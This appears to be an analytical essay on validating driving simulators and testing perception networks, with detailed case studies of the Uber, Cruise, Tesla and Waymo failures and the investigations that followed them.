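No simulator is realistic enough for every purpose, so engineers validate each one for a particular use. For instance, a developer might use a simulator to decide whether one version of a detector reports pedestrians by the time they are 30 metres away on dry, lit streets. The engineers record such encounters, rebuild them in the simulator and run the same detector on the recordings and the simulated versions. They set the permitted difference before seeing the results and include encounters in which the detector failed. A good match supports using the simulator for that detector and camera on that kind of street. Under draft guidance for the UN regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, virtual tests should likewise stay within the scope and capability of the tools.

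Software can measure image quality without running the detector. Lindström and colleagues found that two measures of image similarity tracked BEVFormer's agreement fairly closely across recorded sequences, so a developer could use them to reject bad renderings. But *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) points out that these measures don't establish whether a perception model interprets two images in the same way. A rendering can score well overall even if it blurs a pedestrian the model needs to detect.

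For the car's movement, engineers can sometimes turn a measured difference between simulation and reality into a safety margin. If the real path never deviates from the simulated one by more than a metre, a simulated clearance of 3.5 metres leaves at least 2.5 metres in reality, ignoring differences in timing. Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of their track runs five times each, using the timing measured on the track, and found worst deviations of 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Even with a deviation of 5 metres, the simulated clearance would have to be 7.5 metres to leave 2.5 metres in reality, and none of their seven cases reached that. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

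Conditions that nobody has recorded are harder still. Engineers can use physics to calculate a camera's image of a sunset they have never photographed, but they can't say how small an error in it must be to have no significant effect on the network's output.

Developers can test whether the simulator extrapolates by withholding some of the data. For example, they could build and calibrate it without sunset recordings, use it to predict which pedestrians the detector will miss at sunset, and check the predictions against the withheld recordings. Success with sunset, snow and spray would be a reason to expect success in a condition nobody has recorded, but not proof, because the test can only cover recorded conditions.

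### A result that would settle the question for one network

The developer needs to know what share of a network's real failures recur in simulation. The engineers would collect encounters in which the detector missed a pedestrian on the road, rebuild each one without adjusting the simulator to produce the miss, and run the same version of the detector on it. If the detector missed the pedestrian in all of 59 independent cases, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of such misses recur. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters, collecting 59 misses would take about 590,000 encounters, which a large fleet could supply. To find the misses, the developer would need the same independent review of recordings as for the SPI on late detections.

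The opposite comparison starts with failures that the search found in the simulator, including some under conditions absent from all the engineers' recordings. Engineers would recreate the conditions for each failure on a track for the first time. If most of the failures recur, the search can discover real triggering conditions that nobody had listed. If hardly any recur, the search is mainly finding faults in the simulator.

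Both results are necessary. A simulator that developers have corrected for the conditions of every known miss could reproduce those misses and still be wrong about new conditions. Or the track tests could confirm all its predictions while the fleet keeps reporting misses that disappear when engineers recreate them in simulation. Searching that simulator would not have found those misses. The developer would also have to repeat at least part of the comparison after retraining the network.

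## What four failures on the road show about search and understanding

The causes of accidents partly determine whether searching in simulation or examining a network would prevent them. Four failures are documented well enough to check this. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Tesla cars using driver assistance have crashed in glare and other poor visibility, and Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026.

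For each failure, we can ask whether the fault was in the perception network, the software around it or the specification, and whether engineers could have foreseen the triggering condition. We can also ask whether a search with realistic sensors could have found the failure, and what knowing how the network works would have added.

The four cases come from publicised failures, so they are not a random sample of all failures. Deaths attract investigators, and investigators can explain a readable rule more easily than a network's error, so published accounts probably overstate how often ordinary software is to blame. Even if someone had drawn four failures at random and found ordinary software to blame in three, its true share of all failures could be anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent. Causes also vary among less famous cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo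 cars that detected a flooded lane and slowed but might not stop. In another Waymo recall, NHTSA lists both failing to recognise a construction zone and wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards.

### A woman with a bicycle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. An Uber car, a Volvo fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, was driving itself towards her at about 44 mph (71 km/h). An operator was on board to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

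| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to her | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
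| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delays braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow |

The sensors detected her when the car was still more than 100 metres away. At that speed, braking at 7 m/s² stops a car in about 28 metres, so a correct prediction two seconds before impact would have been early enough.

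Uber's software needed an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it stopped using them whenever the object's class changed. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about seven metres in five seconds, roughly the width of two lanes. A tracker that keeps her earlier positions can measure this movement and predict that she will enter the car's lane. After each change of class, Uber's software had only one position for her and treated her as stationary. If the class then stayed the same, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its own lane.

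Two other rules made the outcome worse. The software waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had introduced because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking. After the delay, it allowed full braking only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the danger, and the brakes had acted at once, it would have hit the pedestrian at under 20 mph instead of about 39.

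The changing labels were an error in perception, but the rule that discarded the pedestrian's positions was ordinary program logic, which a reviewer could have read and questioned. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing, which was a gap in the specification. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's assessment of risks and its supervision of operators.

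The triggering condition was easy to foresee, since people cross roads at night away from marked crossings. A scenario library that included pedestrians only on crossings would have been clearly inadequate.

Search could have found this failure, but only with some kinds of simulated perception. If the simulator had given the planner a perfect list of objects, her class would never have changed and her positions would have remained available. An error model that removed or displaced objects would not have triggered the rule either, unless it also changed their class. Synthetic lidar data might have produced changes in class if the simulator had modelled a person with a bicycle convincingly. Once her class started to change, a search would have needed only the requirement "no collision" to expose the rule.

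Knowing why the network switched between vehicle, bicycle and other might have helped Uber predict similar trouble with a pushchair or a shopping trolley, but Uber didn't need to know this to make the repair. It changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions after the object's class changed, which helps with any object whose class is unstable. Uber reported that the revised software, run on the sensor data from the crash, would have started braking about four seconds before the original time of impact.

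The Volvo also had a factory emergency braking system, which Uber disabled while its own software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the NTSB, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, but the simulations suggest that a second system could have saved the pedestrian even if nobody understood Uber's network.

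### The car that pulled over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The law firm Quinn Emanuel published a *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise* (2024) with a technical reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

The Cruise car braked but hit the woman at about 19 mph, then stopped. Its software registered a collision but classified it as an impact on the car's side. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after such a collision, so the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph.

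One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs while the car was first slowing down, but after the impact it did not classify or track them as part of a pedestrian. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Perception failed to keep track of the woman, and the collision software misjudged where the impact was. Because of these errors, the car followed its rule about pulling over and injured her a second time. A stop at the side of the road is a common minimal risk condition, but moving there is dangerous when someone may be under the car. The specification is at least partly responsible because it allowed the car to move based on an uncertain judgement about the collision.

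Few engineers would have listed the exact sequence, in which another car throws a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane. But it was much easier to foresee the general condition that mattered for the dragging, which is that a person may be lying under or against the car after a collision. Developers could have included that condition in a scenario library without specifying how the person got there.

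Falsification would probably have missed the dragging, because a search for collisions typically ends a run when the car hits someone, and the robotaxi made its worst decision after that. To find the dragging, engineers would have had to continue the simulation and add a requirement such as "do not move while a person may be under the car". They would also have needed a simulator that reproduces a side camera's view of a body on the ground and the impact's effect on the car's other sensors.

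Cruise's driverless cars had not driven enough miles to reliably reveal this kind of failure. When it recalled 950 cars that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The driverless fleet had covered only about 5 million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5.

An analysis of the network might have shown that it relied on a head and torso to recognise a person. Engineers could then have predicted trouble with a pair of legs beside a wheel, and perhaps with partly hidden people in general. But even without this analysis, they could have prevented the dragging with a cautious rule that keeps the car still after contact until someone has checked the camera images. Cars would then sometimes block traffic after harmless bumps, and the rule works only if the car registers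 the contact and the person reads the images correctly.

### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

The Tesla cases come closest to the failures that worry interpretability researchers. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road at all times. A separate function, which Tesla calls "degradation detection", is supposed to detect when glare or fog impairs the cameras and warn the driver. It acts as a runtime monitor.

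NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises nine crashes, including one that was fatal and one that caused an injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

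NHTSA has not published a second-by-second record of what the software registered. A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. At 100 km/h, a car covers 28 metres in a second but needs about 55 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², even if the driver reacts instantly. A warning one second before impact would therefore come too late for the driver to stop, but it would still appear in the log as a warning.

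At least two functions failed: detecting the vehicle ahead and recognising that the cameras were no longer reliable. The choice of sensors may also have contributed. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive, but nobody outside Tesla and the agency can tell from it what Tesla's engineers had found.

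Low sun, fog and dust are among the most obvious triggering conditions for a camera. NHTSA calls them "relatively common", and the Japanese framework described earlier lists low sun in its camera table, so developers didn't need a search algorithm to identify glare as a problem. Search could still have found the combinations of glare, distance and vehicle colour at which detection fails before the warning appears. But when Lindström and colleagues did their study, neural rendering could not yet handle lens flare, so a search using rendered images might have missed the worst cases. Recorded drives and track tests would be better evidence here.

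A large volume of driving data is of little use for finding perception failures if the developer cannot identify them in the data. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla claims that its fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes. But Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labels had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing these crashes, which NHTSA says may have led to under-reporting.

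As in the example of the man at sunset, replaying the camera images would show whether the cameras or the network missed the vehicle ahead. If glare has turned that part of the image completely white, retraining the network cannot recover the vehicle. Examining the network would be most useful if a person can see the vehicle in the images, because it might reveal whether the same weakness affects a pale lorry against a bright sky without glare.

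It could also help with the monitor. Tesla started work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it says eliminates the effects of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars.

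The agency closed its preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026 and moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA (2026) says the analysis will assess whether the system can detect poor visibility and alert the driver early enough to respond. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* gives the number of vehicles as 3,203,754.

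On 2 July, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, most of them about behaviour, data and thresholds. It asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contain, and how long each step takes from when the view is first obscured to the warning. It also asked which updates reduced needless braking, whether they increased missed detections, and why a 2024 update changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. In one request it asked about the logic for recognising poor visibility, but it did not specifically ask how the network recognises another vehicle.

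NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and needless braking.

### Waymo and the stopped school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, a sign that swings out from the side. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, explains why some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon.

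Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to get out of the way. According to Waymo, the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional. The company reported no collisions from this behaviour.

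In the first event that Waymo later identified, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo does not give a second-by-second record of what the software calculated. The Austin school district counted 19 violations that autumn. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes the district's letter about one car that passed a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road.

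The fault was therefore in prediction and planning. The specification also had conflicting requirements: the car had to wait for a school bus and also not obstruct one, and waiting did not reliably take priority. Stopping for a school bus is a basic part of driving in the United States, so any US scenario library should include it. It was less obvious that the new prediction method would change how an existing rule behaved.

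This failure was probably the easiest of the four to find by search. Since sensing worked, a simulator could have supplied a perfect list of objects, as long as it ran the real prediction software. The requirement is also simple. Once the car has stopped, it must not move until the lights are off and the stop arm is in. Lee's differential stress testing, which compares two versions, seems well suited to such an update.

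The recall report does not state whether the prediction method is a neural network. If it is, an explanation of why it wrongly predicted what the vehicles would do could help Waymo predict errors around fire engines or trams. Waymo changed the software so that waiting for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. As in Tempe, engineers could correct a rule without knowing why its input was wrong. But the correction covers only school buses, and the same wrong prediction could still affect other decisions.

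### More violations after the repair

Waymo decided on the repair on 30 October 2025 and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025).

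The school district disagreed that the problem was solved. In a letter of 20 November, it reported five incidents that month after software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of these cars may not yet have had the final repair, since Waymo finished installing it on 17 November. But the district told CBS News that it issued a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the fault (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused.

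A violation on 12 January 2026 shows why repairing one cause may not remove the hazard. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an empty Waymo car that stopped on a clear morning in Austin for a school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus.

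The car stopped correctly, then committed the violation because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. This could happen without the software concluding that it was blocking anyone. The NTSB has not explained why the system needed a person's answer. If perception was uncertain about flashing lights in good weather, knowledge of the network might help explain why. A search that tested only the driving software and assumed that remote assistants always answer correctly would have missed the violation.

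Five human drivers also passed the same bus, one of them while following the Waymo car. That gives some support to Waymo's comparison with people, although one incident is not enough to estimate average rates. The violations came to light because the bus carried cameras that record passing cars. Similar mistakes in places without such cameras may remain unknown.

The NTSB also began looking into a violation on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully address the problem.

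On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's aim to identify the causes of these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

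Even if most incidents happened after the repair, they did not necessarily become more frequent. In an invented example with 20 incidents in the nine school weeks before the repair and 25 in the 16 school weeks after it, the weekly rate falls from 2.2 to 1.6. That would still be a poor result for a repair that was supposed to end the problem.

Waymo's statement is better evidence than it may seem. The recall report lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 34 over 20 school weeks. Receiving none would be strong evidence of a large improvement if the police and schools were watching as closely as before and the cars met as many buses.

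Ten weeks without a citation would not show that the cars never pass stopped buses, because a violation can go uncited, as the first event on Waymo's own list did. If the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses a week, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate was below about one in 6,700 encounters. If only one violation in four led to a citation, ten weeks without a citation would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate was below about one in 1,700. To learn the true rate, Waymo or the agency would have to review a sample of encounters, including unreported ones.

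Any improvement since March could have several causes. Waymo may have retrained its remote assistants, changed the software again or altered its routes. Engineers would need to test these causes separately to know whether the improvement will last.

### Which evidence survives an update

Before release, developers can test a repair on the events that prompted it. If the new software had waited correctly in reconstructions of all 12 cited encounters, developers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it handles at least 78 per cent of similar encounters, assuming the 12 are representative. More tests with varied traffic would give a more precise estimate. But the car did stop in the January incident, so even a perfect result on the original fault would not have addressed the cause of that incident.

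The August release shows a more general problem, which is that evidence from one version may not apply to the next. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, according to NPR. The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but Waymo says the premature starts appeared only after it changed the prediction method. An engineer who checked that the rule's code was identical in both versions could have wrongly concluded that the old test results still applied.

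Developers can reuse some evidence after an update. A measurement of brake performance stays valid if the brakes, tyres and control software are the same. Test results for a planning rule are harder to reuse, because the rule may now receive different predictions. Retraining a perception network puts even more of the evidence in doubt, since it can change detections of every kind of object, and the planner may respond differently to each.

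Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and look for different decisions. If the old version stays stopped beside a bus and the new one would set off, they can see the mistake before anyone installs the update, without simulating what happens next. If 10,000 representative encounters produce no relevant difference, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 3,300 such encounters would produce one. They can then keep more of the old evidence about school buses, but not about roadworks or pedestrians.

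This comparison also misses errors that both versions share. If both miss the same pedestrian, their decisions will match, and the engineers will have no reason to investigate.

NHTSA is asking Tesla for similar comparisons. Tesla frequently uses "regressions" as a measure of system performance in its internal documents, and the agency wants to know how Tesla defines the term and whether the definition has changed. In software engineering, a regression usually means that something worked in an earlier version and no longer does. If Tesla changed how it counted regressions when it changed the software, a lower count would not necessarily mean that the new version was safer in fog.
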